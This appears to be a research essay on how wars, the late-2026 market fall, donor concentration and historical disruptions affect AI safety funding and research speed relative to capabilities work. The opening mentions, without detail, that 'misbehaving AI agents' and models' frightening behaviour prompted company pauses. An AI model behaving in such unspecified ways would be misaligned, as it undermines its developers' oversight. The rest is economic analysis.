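Capabilities research was still moving so fast in the autumn that Amodei asked companies to hold back, and the delays that OpenAI and Anthropic announced came from their own safety decisions. The war removed a third of the helium supply but delayed frontier training less than one group of misbehaving AI agents did.

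This comparison covers only the first nine months of the war, and growth might have been even faster in peacetime. AI spending was already booming when the war began, which could have hidden a large loss of growth.

### What the war meant for safety research

Transformer's list of five dangers did not include harm to safety research. The war could have harmed it through the same channels, for example if a fall in technology shares had made donors poorer or if governments had moved money from AI institutes to defence. But the war may have affected safety researchers as little as it affected capabilities researchers, since few of either work near the Gulf and the companies that employ many of them had more money to spend than ever.

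By contrast, the best-documented changes in safety research that year were at Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave it priority during their own pauses. Both companies were reacting to the behaviour of their own models, so these moves are not evidence that wars help alignment. They do suggest that f can rise quickly inside a company when its models' behaviour frightens its leaders. A government that feared losing a war would probably want those researchers to do other work.

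### Data centres as targets

The war also produced what the two Takshashila researchers called the first confirmed military attack on data centres. According to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026), drones hit two facilities in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, and another drone landed close enough to a facility in Bahrain to damage it. The strikes cut power, and the water used to put out the fires caused more damage. In early March AWS estimated that fully restoring power and connections would take at least a day.

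Six months later, Amazon gave up on restoring its Bahrain facility and one of its UAE zones, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reported that some customers had permanently lost their data. Most customers had been able to start again in other regions, using backups or whatever data they could still copy.

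These sites served banks, businesses and government offices, so losing them had little effect on AI research. The effect on future sites could be larger. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* notes that data centres are enormous, cannot move and take a long time to replace. Iran has threatened Stargate UAE, a planned ten-square-mile AI campus, and the UAE is reportedly reviewing the project. Builders who avoid the Gulf will probably build elsewhere, which would delay some capacity but not reduce the total for long.

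Between 8 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three sites of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in reply to Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. The first site, at Sasovo, held two of the three supercomputers on which Yandex trains its language models, and the last, at Vladimir, held the third. Yandex's largest data centre, in Kaluga, lost several modules.

Early accounts of the damage conflicted. Four specialists interviewed for Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), first published on the science site T-invariant, were convinced the damage was serious. Yandex cools its machines with outside air, so soot, which conducts electricity and can short-circuit circuit boards, could have reached them even where the fire did not. The specialists thought cleaning could take months and replacing ruined Nvidia chips could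 take years, because Russia has trouble buying them. *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026) reported that Yandex at first declined to comment on the supercomputers. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) reported that on 26 October the company announced that all three were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places.

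The specialists reasoned largely from the design of the cooling system, and Yandex had customers and shareholders to reassure, so neither account is reliable on its own. Even by Yandex's account, the supercomputers were still offline more than two weeks after the strikes. During that time, the part of c that depends on large training runs was close to zero at Yandex. Neither COVID-19 nor the helium shortage had anywhere near that effect on the industry as a whole.

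Yandex brought back its customer services first. Kommersant's *«Яндекс» заявил о возвращении к привычному режиму работы облаков* (2026) reported that the company restored the main parts of its cloud platform by 23 October and declared it fully back to normal from 19 November, six weeks after the first strike. In its statement about the supercomputers, Yandex also mentioned returning them to its services before using them for training. A frontier developer that lost a data centre would have the same reasons to serve paying customers before running experiments. Its safety researchers would then wait for computing power alongside its capabilities researchers, unless the company had decided beforehand to give them priority.

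The strikes had little effect on the worldwide AI race, because Russia was already years behind the leaders. An attack on the sites where American or Chinese companies train their strongest models would affect the race more, and those companies would probably respond by hiding or guarding their data centres. Outside groups such as METR would then find it harder to get in.

Most of the data survived. Yandex had restored access to 99.99% of the files in its consumer storage service by December, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026). But Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reported that 2.84% of customer data on Yandex's cloud platform was gone, because the equipment was too badly damaged and the customers had no backups there. A frontier company almost certainly keeps copies of its models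 in several places. A small research group that stores years of experimental records with one provider may have no other copy, but it could cheaply keep one in another country.

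## Funding records of safety research and its exposure to a crash

A few donors pay for most of the safety research done outside companies and governments, and many of them made their fortunes in technology companies whose shares would fall in an AI crash. Most independent safety groups have small budgets and few other sources of money, so they would probably be among the first to suffer if funding ran short.

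### Who pays

The largest donor organisation is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing new people into the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. Grant recipients often spend commitments over several years, so research grows more slowly than these figures do.

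Other donors are much smaller. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) collects estimates for them, many of them best guesses, and cautions that some money may be counted twice because funders give through one another. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. The total on its website rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026, and the *Bulletin* doubles that increase to estimate the full year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $34 million in 2025, mostly to work on AI.

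A simple measure of concentration is the largest funder's share of the total.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, projected |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | $1,000 million or more |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million or more | about $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $34 million | $34 million if unchanged |
| Coefficient Giving's share of these three | 79% | 72% |

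The true shares are lower because the table omits Schmidt Sciences and many smaller funders. But Coefficient Giving's share would be as low as half only if those funders gave more than $250 million in total in 2025.

Having several funders doesn't fully protect a research group from a crash either. FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies how AI systems fail, secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the group's main supporters, and at least two of the three depend heavily on technology fortunes.

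Government institutes rely on taxes, so they are less exposed to share prices. Britain put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, while the equivalent American body received $10 million for the 2024 financial year. Both amounts are small beside what Coefficient Giving now commits in a year. A recession might not hurt such institutes immediately. In 2009 the American stimulus package gave the National Institutes of Health about $10 billion extra and the National Science Foundation about $3 billion. But the following year Britain froze its science budget in cash terms for four years.

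The companies' own teams are harder to count because their staff and chips often serve both safety and capabilities. McAleese counted about 400 people in the field in 2022 and estimated about 1,100 in 2025, including people at companies. By comparison, Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the time of its share sale.

Company teams also have to compete for resources with colleagues whose work brings in revenue. In 2023 OpenAI promised its "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's co-leader Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, saying that it had been struggling for compute, and OpenAI dissolved the team. The company was growing quickly at the time, and would presumably find such a promise even harder to keep in a crash.

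A small example from an actual downturn supports the same conclusion. Technology shares fell sharply in 2022, and many companies cut staff over the following months. In early 2023, soon after announcing a new investment of billions of dollars in OpenAI, Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team, which advised product designers on the risks of AI. The team didn't do alignment research, and Microsoft kept other staff working on responsible AI, but the company was cutting costs while investing more in AI.

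### What the donors own

Nobody publishes a full account of what safety donors own, but the origins of their money give a rough picture. Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together supplied about 87% of the 2025 total in the table, and both rely mainly on founders of technology companies. That figure overstates the exposure, since donors can sell their shares and buy other assets, and Coefficient Giving has been recruiting new donors. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that in 2025 the organization more than doubled the funding it directed from sources other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation.

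But some donors have become more dependent on AI in particular. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, he and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021 and also holds cryptocurrency. For 2020 to 2024, he tied his minimum giving to the price of the cryptocurrency ether, pledging grants worth at least 20,000 ether a year at that year's lowest price. He gave more than the minimum, about $51 million in 2024 against a pledge of $42 million.

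The OpenAI Foundation is an extreme case because its ability to pay depends on the value of one AI company. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the foundation received a stake of about 26%, then worth around $130 billion. It said it would spend $25 billion on health and on "AI resilience", which covers protecting society from risks that AI creates. It is unclear how much of this will reach alignment researchers.

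An earlier fall in technology shares contributed within months to a cut in Open Philanthropy's planned giving. In July 2022, it reduced the amount it planned to give that year to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for cost-effective ways to help poor people, from $500 million to $350 million. One reason was that the assets of its main donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, had lost much of their value since the end of 2021. The cut fell on global health, so it is weak evidence of how they would treat AI safety.

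### What happened when FTX failed

The safety field has suddenly lost one of its biggest donors once already. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was a leading supporter of effective altruism. In February 2022 he and colleagues launched the FTX Future Fund to support work on the long-term future, including AI safety. They hoped to give at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion. By the end of June the fund had committed about $132 million across all its causes.

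On 10 November the fund's staff resigned, warning that it probably could not honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. People who had left jobs to start projects had no income, and more people were looking for grants than before the fund existed.

Groups could lose even money they had already received, because a bankrupt company's creditors can try to recover its gifts. The Alignment Research Center said it would return a grant of $1.25 million. Effective Ventures, a group of charities at the centre of effective altruism, agreed in 2023 to pay back about $27 million. A group that had kept such a grant as a reserve would have lost it just when it needed the money.

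Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost FTX funding and replaced some of it. But it also paused most of its new commitments to long-term causes until the end of January 2023 while it worked out how much it could afford, and afterwards it required projects to meet a higher standard. As a result, even groups that had never dealt with FTX found it harder to raise money for a few months.

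By one measure, funding recovered within about two years, since Coefficient Giving's $168 million for AI safety in 2024 was more than the Future Fund had committed to all causes by mid-2022. But it took until 2026 for funding to match the $1 billion a year that the fund had said it might give.

FTX's collapse had little effect on capabilities research. FTX had invested $500 million in Anthropic earlier in 2022, and Anthropic kept the money. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after the bankruptcy filing, and investors rushed into AI. In the formula, f fell for part of the field while c stayed close to 1, which is the worst combination for alignment.

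The recovery of safety funding after FTX collapsed is weak evidence that it would survive an AI crash, because FTX failed for reasons unrelated to AI and other donors still had money. The excitement that followed ChatGPT also increased interest in safety and raised the value of some donors' stakes in AI companies. An AI crash would reduce the wealth of most large donors at once, and there might be nobody left who could replace the lost funding.

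### Foundations in the recession of 2008 and 2009

The last deep recession is a better test of what happens when many donors lose money together. American foundations' assets fell by about 17% in 2008, but according to the Foundation Center, which tracked their grants, their giving fell by only about 2% in 2009. The researchers Rob Reich and Christopher Wimer found that total American giving, most of which comes from individuals, fell by about 13% after inflation over the two years.

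Foundation giving held up in the recession partly because of how foundations set their budgets. American law requires most private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, but they may pay more, and many base their payouts on their average assets over several years. Some also chose to maintain or increase their giving despite the recession. Bill Gates announced in January 2009 that his foundation had lost about 20% of its assets but would raise its spending from $3.3 billion to $3.8 billion, about 7% of its remaining assets.

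By contrast, American venture investment, which pays for many young technology companies, fell by more than a third in 2009. If safety groups relied only on large, diversified foundations and AI developers only on venture investors, a similar recession would slow capabilities research much more than safety research.

Neither half of that comparison fits AI well today. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta can pay for research out of profits from their other businesses, though they now borrow to build data centres. For safety research, a foundation with a mixed portfolio is a much safer source of funding than a living donor with most of his wealth in a few companies. The JEHT Foundation, which funded criminal justice reform in the United States, closed in January 2009 because its donors had invested with the fraudster Bernard Madoff. Foundations as a whole were still giving almost as much as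 before, but JEHT's grantees lost their funder, much as FTX's did 14 years later.

### The market fall of late 2026

Shares in AI companies had dropped several times earlier in 2026 and recovered quickly. Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) notes that one of these falls, in September, followed Amodei's call to slow AI development. Chip shares recovered within about a week, but the episode suggests that anything that makes investors expect slower AI progress, including a successful campaign for caution, can make safety donors poorer.

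The autumn fall lasted longer. Investors were already worried in October about the debt of companies that rent out AI chips. On 5 November, two days after Democrats won the midterm elections and voters in several places backed limits on data centres, the Nasdaq index fell 5.5%. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, put the index's fall from its October record at 11.9%. The chip designer AMD lost 17.3% in a day. A leadership crisis at Nvidia then deepened the fall, and by 20 November seven of the largest technology companies had lost more than $4 trillion of market value in about six weeks, by AFP's calculation in The Standard (2026).

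Prices partly recovered at the end of the month. By 1 December the broader S&P 500 was 5.3% below its record, up from more than 11% below, according to AP's *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026). But on 4 December the Nasdaq fell another 2.4%, to about 12% below its record, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026), which also mentions news that OpenAI was falling behind its revenue targets for the quarter.

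Lenders reacted more sharply than shareholders. Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* reported that some banks that had been competing to finance data centres became reluctant within days of the 5 November fall, even when a company such as Google guaranteed the debt. Yet Goldman Sachs expected borrowing by the largest cloud companies to rise from $250 billion in 2026 to $420 billion in 2027. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reported that by 25 November investors were demanding a yield of almost 18% on some bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. A yield that high means they saw a serious chance that CoreWeave would not repay them.

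The effect on AI investment plans so far has been uneven:

- OpenAI cut its fundraising target, and the rating agency S&P Global lowered its outlook for Meta's credit to negative, as Ma (2026), in *AI boom hits a wall on Wall Street*, reported at the end of October.
- Many AI and infrastructure companies pushed their plans to sell shares to the public into 2027, according to Reuters' *Anthropic shares tumble after record IPO as AI trade faces reality check*.
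- Developers had already delayed or withdrawn at least 47 large American data-centre projects in 2026, or failed to get approval for them, by a count that 정 (2026), in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*, relayed from the Financial Times in October. Shortages of power and slow permits were as much to blame as money.
- About 30% of the capacity that Americans expected to add in 2028 could be at risk if governments pause construction, according to a Reuters estimate that NDTV cites.

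Stronger companies could still raise money. On 1 December Amazon was seeking $13 billion from investors, and a developer of frontier models had just agreed to a $7.2 billion data-centre lease, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). Most of the cancelled or delayed capacity would have opened months or years later, so the fall probably had little effect on capabilities research during 2026. If it slows research, it will do so in 2027 and 2028.

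There is little sign yet of cuts in safety grants either. Coefficient Giving made its largest commitments in August, before prices fell, and grantees may have years to spend them. A two-month fall is weak evidence of what donors would do if their shares stayed low for several years.

### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic went public this fall, pricing its shares at $83 on 18 November. They closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, fell below $83 the following week, and reached $110.76 on 1 December.

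Anthropic's IPO and a private sale to Google, Nvidia and other companies together raised nearly $120 billion, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Falls Over 9% Day After Record IPO*. That is much less than the roughly $900 billion that Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* says the company has committed to pay for computing power and data centres. If revenue stopped growing, Anthropic would have to keep raising money or renegotiate those contracts.

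The same sale also created a very large pool of expected charitable money. *Voluntary, revocable* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three routes through which it would come. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares into a Public Benefit Fund. Its employees have pledged shares, and the company matches each one with up to three more. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their holdings. All of this is in Anthropic shares, so its value moves with the share price. Canelakes gives estimates for the first two routes at prices up to $95. The rest of this table scales those estimates and the founders' pledge in proportion to the price.

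| Anthropic's share price | Company fund, employees' pledges and matching | Founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|
| $83 (sale price) | $136 billion | $112 billion |
| $87.64 (23 November) | $144 billion | $118 billion |
| $95 (early trading, 19 November) | $156 billion | $128 billion |
| $110.76 (1 December) | $182 billion | $149 billion |

With the founders excluded, a one-dollar change in the share price changes expected gifts by about $1.6 billion, more than the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving planned to commit to AI safety in all of 2026. If 1% of the money in the first column went to safety research, it would exceed the total that the three funders in the earlier table gave in 2025 by more than $900 million.

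Nobody has promised that 1%. Anthropic has said how it will spend some smaller sums, including $200 million to study AI's effects on jobs and $150 million for a programme that places young workers at non-profits. None of the charitable gifts that Canelakes lists is for alignment research. Anthropic has also given $40 million to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, but that is political spending. The company has not said when its Public Benefit Fund will start making grants.

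The founders' pledges are legally only "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders may have to wait a year before they can sell all their shares. Many employees can't sell or give away most of theirs until the spring of 2027. Even then, they may put the shares into donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for distributing money to working charities.

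These delays matter because AI investment and safety donations depend on the same share price at different times. Anthropic could spend the proceeds of its sale on chips immediately, while safety groups need the price to still be high when the donors can sell. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the research firm PitchBook expects 2027 to be the weakest year for the shares, partly because many holders will be free to sell then.

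Safety groups could repeat the mistake many made with FTX if they hire on the strength of these promises. Some non-profits are being careful. The head of the Wild Animal Initiative, which gets much of its support from effective altruists, told the Associated Press in a story carried by KSL that the movement had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. This is harder for safety groups than for an animal charity if nearly all the safety groups' potential funders own shares in AI companies.

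Other funders may also be planning around Anthropic's money. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said in July that the organization might spend faster because of growing AI wealth. If donors give more now because they expect others to take over later, a crash would leave less money from both new and existing donors.

### What each side can fall back on

Safety research has a big advantage in a crash because it is cheap. If each of the 1,100 people in McAleese's 2025 count cost $300,000 a year in pay and overheads, the whole field would cost $330 million a year. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion in commitments for 2026 alone could cover that for three years. The four largest technology companies spent that much on buildings and equipment in less than 11 hours, on average, during the third quarter of 2026.

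The field costs so little that one determined donor could fund it through a long depression, although experiments on large models would add to the cost. Donors can also pay several years of grants in advance, if they do so before their assets fall.

AI companies have much larger fixed costs. A developer that stops spending falls behind its rivals, and one that has signed long contracts for data centres may have to pay for them even without customers. When a company depends on loans, its trouble also spreads to its lenders and suppliers. The European Central Bank has warned, according to The Standard, that companies in the AI supply chain have stakes in one another and commitments to one another, which make their debts harder to judge.

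However, a failed AI company's chips would go to new owners, and its engineers would find other jobs. When a safety research group runs out of grants, its staff may also find other jobs, but often in capabilities research, which pays better. If armed forces funded the work that private investors had abandoned, money for capabilities research could also return quickly.

### A donor whose assets halve

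How much a crash would cut safety funding depends heavily on the rule donors use to decide how much to give. *Longtermist Funders*, an online directory, has put Moskovitz's wealth at about $17 billion and his yearly giving at about $700 million, or about 4.1% of his assets. These figures are rough and probably out of date, but they are good enough to illustrate a hypothetical donor.

Suppose a crash halves the imaginary donor's assets to $8.5 billion, and they stay there for three years. For simplicity, the table doesn't adjust the assets for investment returns or grants paid out.

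| Payout rule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Average, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1% of current assets | $350 million | $350 million | $350 million | 50% |
| 4.1% of average assets over three years | $583 million | $467 million | $350 million | 67% |
| 7% of current assets, the Gates Foundation's rate in 2009 | $595 million | $595 million | $595 million | 85% |
| The same amount as before | $700 million | $700 million | $700 million | 100% |

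The donor could afford the last rule for a long time. With no investment returns, $8.5 billion would pay $700 million a year for about 12 years, and with returns of 5% a year it would last 19. But if prices recover, a donor who sold shares at half their former price gives up two dollars of later wealth for every dollar spent during the slump. The spending is still worthwhile if the research is worth more than twice as much during the slump as it would be later, for instance because developers are close to building dangerous systems.

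These percentages can be compared with the 52–71% of normal speed that safety research would need to come out ahead if developers regained half the time they lost in a crash. If research speed is proportional to funding, safety research falls behind under the first rule and comes out ahead under the last two. The three-year average falls inside the range. If progress instead grows with the square root of spending, as one forum writer guessed, halving the money cuts the speed only to 71%, and safety research roughly breaks even, even under the first rule.

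The donor could also protect AI safety funding by cutting other causes, an option the table leaves out. If AI safety normally gets half of the $700 million, the donor could keep that half intact under any of the four rules. Under the first rule, that would mean giving nothing to global health or animal welfare for three years, which few donors would be willing to do.

A milder fall in the market could do more damage to alignment than a severe one. If shares drop by a third but Alphabet and Microsoft keep buying chips out of their profits, c stays close to 1 and any cut in safety grants is a net loss. To avoid that, a donor would have to set a payout rule in advance and sell some AI shares while prices were still high.

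## Historical statistics on setbacks after wars, pandemics and depressions

A donor with a sensible payout rule can keep paying salaries through a crash, but a research field may lose more than money in a disaster. In past wars, pandemics and depressions, scientists have lost colleagues, laboratories, banks and access to foreign journals. Economists have measured what happened to research and cities afterwards, in one case for nearly half a century. Their results are the best evidence on how long a shock lasts (D) and how much of a field's strength comes back (r).

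These economists compared people, firms and places that suffered more with others that suffered less. None of them compared research that made a technology safer with research that made it more powerful. Their results apply to alignment only as far as the groups they compared resemble safety researchers and AI developers.

### How to measure a setback

Research output changes for many reasons during a war or a slump, so a before-and-after comparison can overstate or understate the disaster's effect. Most of the studies therefore use a method called difference in differences. Suppose a university department whose building burns down goes from 20 papers a year before a war to 12 after it, while a similar department with an intact building goes from 20 to 16. The first department lost eight papers a year, but it would probably have lost four of them without the fire, so the fire accounts for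 the other four.

The method cancels out any losses both departments suffered, so it can't measure the total damage from a war. That matters less here, because the question is how alignment fares relative to capabilities. If the burned department represented safety research and the intact one capabilities research, f would be 0.6 and c would be 0.8, and alignment would lose ground. But the method also cancels out any catch-up both groups shared, so it gives little help with regained time (G).

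### Lost scientists and lost buildings

German universities suffered two shocks within 12 years. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome academics, including about 15% of physicists, chemists and mathematicians. Göttingen lost more than half of its mathematicians, while some departments elsewhere lost nobody. During the Second World War, Allied bombing destroyed some university buildings but not others.

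Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, used both shocks to compare the value of scientists and buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, which would move a median department to about the 42nd percentile if output across departments followed a bell curve. Losing 10% of its buildings reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, which would move the same department to about the 48th percentile.

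The difference in duration was even larger. Bombed departments had recovered by 1961, but departments that lost scientists were still behind in 1980. Dismissing star scientists did much more damage than dismissing others. Leading scientists attract other good ones, so departments that lost their best people also tended to recruit less well afterwards.

Newer evidence from Ukraine is consistent with this so far. *War and Science in Ukraine* (Ganguli and Waldinger, 2023) found that Ukraine's research paper output fell by about 10% after the Russian invasion of 2022. About 22% of the country's top universities had suffered physical damage, and about 5% of its most productive scientists were publishing from foreign institutions. Ganguli and Waldinger attributed the fall in output mainly to the loss of people. Their data cover only the first part of the war, before anyone could know how many scientists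 would return.

For AI, these results suggest that a disaster that killed or scattered experienced researchers would do more lasting harm than one that only damaged their offices. The safety field has few experienced people. By McAleese's count for 2025, a 10% loss would be about 110 people, and the harm would depend on who they were.

The German result is less gloomy for alignment because scientists who leave one place may continue their work in another. Many of the dismissed chemists went to the United States, where patenting by American inventors later rose by about 31% in the refugees' fields. Alignment research also benefits everyone who builds AI, so a researcher who moves from a war zone to a safe country can still contribute to the field, although the move may delay their work by a year or two.

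The safety field is also growing, whereas a German department had a limited number of posts. McAleese's counts for 2022 and 2025 imply growth of about 40% a year, which would replace a loss of 10% of the field's headcount in about four months. Replacing the lost experience would take much longer, and a disaster might also stop the growth.

The mild effect of bombing is harder to apply to AI. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) note in *The returns to physical capital* that Waldinger's result fits generic equipment that a university can buy on the open market. German chemists could get new benches and glassware once the economy revived. Very few plants make advanced AI chips, and replacing them may take years, so a war that destroyed these plants could slow capabilities research for much longer than bombing slowed German chemistry.

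### Bombed cities and the places that never caught up

Allied air raids on Japan destroyed almost half the buildings in 66 cities, and some cities lost as much as half their population through death and flight. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002), the best-known study of recovery from bombing, compared heavily bombed cities with lightly bombed and undamaged ones. Most bombed cities had returned to their former rank by size within about 15 years.

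Davis and Weinstein concluded that even a large temporary shock does not change a city's size in the long run. In their explanation, lasting features of a place, such as a natural harbour or a broad plain, decide where cities grow, while the benefits of crowding together affect how large they become. They later found that bombed cities tended to recover even the particular industries they had before the war.

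By that reasoning, the chip industry would probably return to Taiwan and AI laboratories to San Francisco if people were free to rebuild there. But the study measured each city's size relative to other Japanese cities, so it doesn't show how far Japan as a whole fell behind. A city can also regain its population without recovering the knowledge of the engineers who died.

Between 1900 and 1970, population grew about 0.75 percentage points a year more slowly in the cities of the American West worst affected by the 1906 San Francisco earthquake than in unaffected ones. That difference would leave a city about 40% smaller by 1970 than it would otherwise have been. Many migrants were moving to the region when the earthquake struck, and many of them chose undamaged towns instead, which gave later migrants reason to follow them.

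Safety research is a young field that depends on newcomers, so it may respond to a disaster more like the American West did than like Japan. If a disaster made safety research look like an unreliable career for two or three years, students might choose other work, and later students would follow them. AI companies also rely on newcomers, but they pay more and would probably find it easier to attract people again.

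### Cut off from the best research

Scientists can lose access to other people's work even when they keep their colleagues and buildings. The First World War separated scientists in Britain, France and later the United States from those in Germany and Austria-Hungary. After the war, scientists from the victorious countries organised a boycott of their former enemies that lasted until June 1926.

Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, examined how well research still moved between the opposing camps during and after the First World War. Using the stamps that Harvard's librarians put on each journal, they calculated that a leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before the war, about 500 days in 1917 and still about 100 days in the early 1920s. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but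 only seven between 1915 and 1918.

The economists then examined 35,126 papers in leading journals from 1905 to 1930. The share of references to recent research from the other camp fell by about 85%, relative to references to research from home. Scientists kept citing older work from the other camp much as before, which suggests they hadn't seen the new work rather than refused to cite it. Citations of new work had only partly recovered by 1930, four years after the boycott ended.

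To measure the effect of this isolation, Iaria and colleagues compared scientists who had relied on the best research from the enemy camp with scientists who had relied on the best research from home. American biochemists, for example, depended heavily on work from abroad, unlike American biologists. After 1914 the biochemists published about 30% fewer papers a year than the comparison with biologists would predict. The economists checked more than 6,500 obituaries and found no sign that deaths explained the decline. The result also held when they left out chemists, many of whom had been developing weapons.

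The losses were largest near the frontier. Scientists who had depended on the top 1% of research lost at least twice as much output as those who had depended on the top 3% or 5%. In absolute terms, more productive scientists lost 5 to 15 times as much output as less productive ones.

Outside safety researchers resemble the American biochemists because they depend on the companies for access to the strongest models. A government at war could end that access in a day. Models that anyone can download would be a partial substitute, but the 1914 result suggests that second-best models could be much less useful than the best ones.

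To illustrate the formula for months of safety work using the 30% figure, suppose capabilities research runs for 24 months at 0.42 of normal speed, the highest rate estimated earlier for a chip shortage. If outside safety researchers work 30% more slowly than that, f is 0.29. With no catch-up afterwards, they end the shock about three months further behind developers. If dangerous AI was 48 months of normal work away and their access never returned, they would lose another 11 months of work before it arrived.

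Safety teams inside the companies would avoid this loss, and most outside researchers need more than access, so the real figures could differ a lot. The more durable lesson is that peace doesn't automatically restore cooperation. The fighting lasted a little over four years, but the boycott continued for more than seven years after the war ended because scientists on the winning side wanted to punish those on the losing side.

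Digital records make some of this less likely to happen again. A researcher can now download a new paper within hours of its release, and copies on many servers would survive a war better than journals on a ship. But companies keep many of their methods secret, and a conflict between the United States and China might lead both countries to publish even less.

### A pandemic that left little trace

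The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed about 675,000 Americans. It lasted from mid-1918 to April 1919, and most deaths came in a wave that began in September, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *How is innovation impacted by social distancing*. Cities closed schools, banned public gatherings and quarantined the sick for a few weeks to several months. Inventors who could not meet might have exchanged fewer ideas.

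*Lockdowns and Innovation* (Berkes, Deschenes and colleagues, 2025) compares monthly patenting in 50 large American cities. These cities had 21% of the country's population and 39% of its patent filings, according to Adhikari's summary for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, also titled *Lockdowns and innovation*. Cities with longer restrictions did not patent less during the pandemic than cities with shorter ones, and afterwards they patented more.

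Berkes and colleagues suggest that the restrictions may have protected other things inventors needed, perhaps by limiting illness or helping local businesses survive. Their comparison measures the effect of the restrictions, not of the virus, so it would not detect a drop in patenting that influenza caused equally in every city. The researchers were cautious about applying the result to COVID-19, according to the University of Toronto Mississauga's *Pandemic restrictions don’t hamper innovation*.

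Still, it fits the record of AI research in 2020, when training runs kept growing even though surveys found that researchers were working fewer hours. A disruption of a few months leaves most people, equipment and funding in place, so researchers can resume unfinished projects. Such a disruption would give alignment researchers almost no extra time, but would probably not damage their field much either.

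The result is much weaker evidence about a pandemic that lasted several years or killed a large share of working adults, because the 1918 virus killed well under 1% of Americans.

### Inventors and companies in the Depression

The Great Depression is the closest historical match for the outcome many people fear, in which an industry keeps going while small research groups run out of money. American output fell by 26%, and about a third of the country's banks suspended operations. Most banks were local then, so an inventor's access to money depended on where he lived.

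*Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation* (Babina, Bernstein and colleagues, 2023) compares patents from areas hit hard by the banking crisis of the Great Depression with patents from less affected areas. Independent inventors, who worked outside companies, had been the largest source of American invention. In the harder-hit areas, their patenting fell sharply and did not recover. It fell most among young and inexperienced inventors, and the lost patents tended to be of lower quality.

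Babina and colleagues attribute most of the decline to lost finance. Before the crisis, patenting had followed similar trends in both kinds of area. Patenting fell in every major class of technology, and the loss of local customers did not explain the decline.

Meanwhile, large firms increased their patenting, again especially through young and inexperienced inventors. *Crisis Innovation*, an earlier version of the study, found that some independent inventors moved into firms, where they eventually produced more influential patents. Later inventors cited patents from the harder-hit areas about as often as before, even though those areas produced fewer patents. The crisis therefore harmed American technology less than the fall in independent patenting suggests.

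This is reassuring about technology in general but worrying about alignment. Small safety groups resemble independent inventors, since both depend on a few nearby funders and have little to fall back on. The biggest AI developers resemble large firms. Suppose 100 independent safety researchers lose their grants and 60 join AI companies, 20 on safety teams and 40 on capabilities teams. Total research staff falls by only 40, but safety research loses 80 people and capabilities research gains 40.

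The loss would be smaller if more of them joined safety teams, and some might do better work there with stronger models and more chips. But the teams' budgets and priorities would then depend on the companies, and nobody outside could check the companies' claims the way METR and Redwood did at OpenAI.

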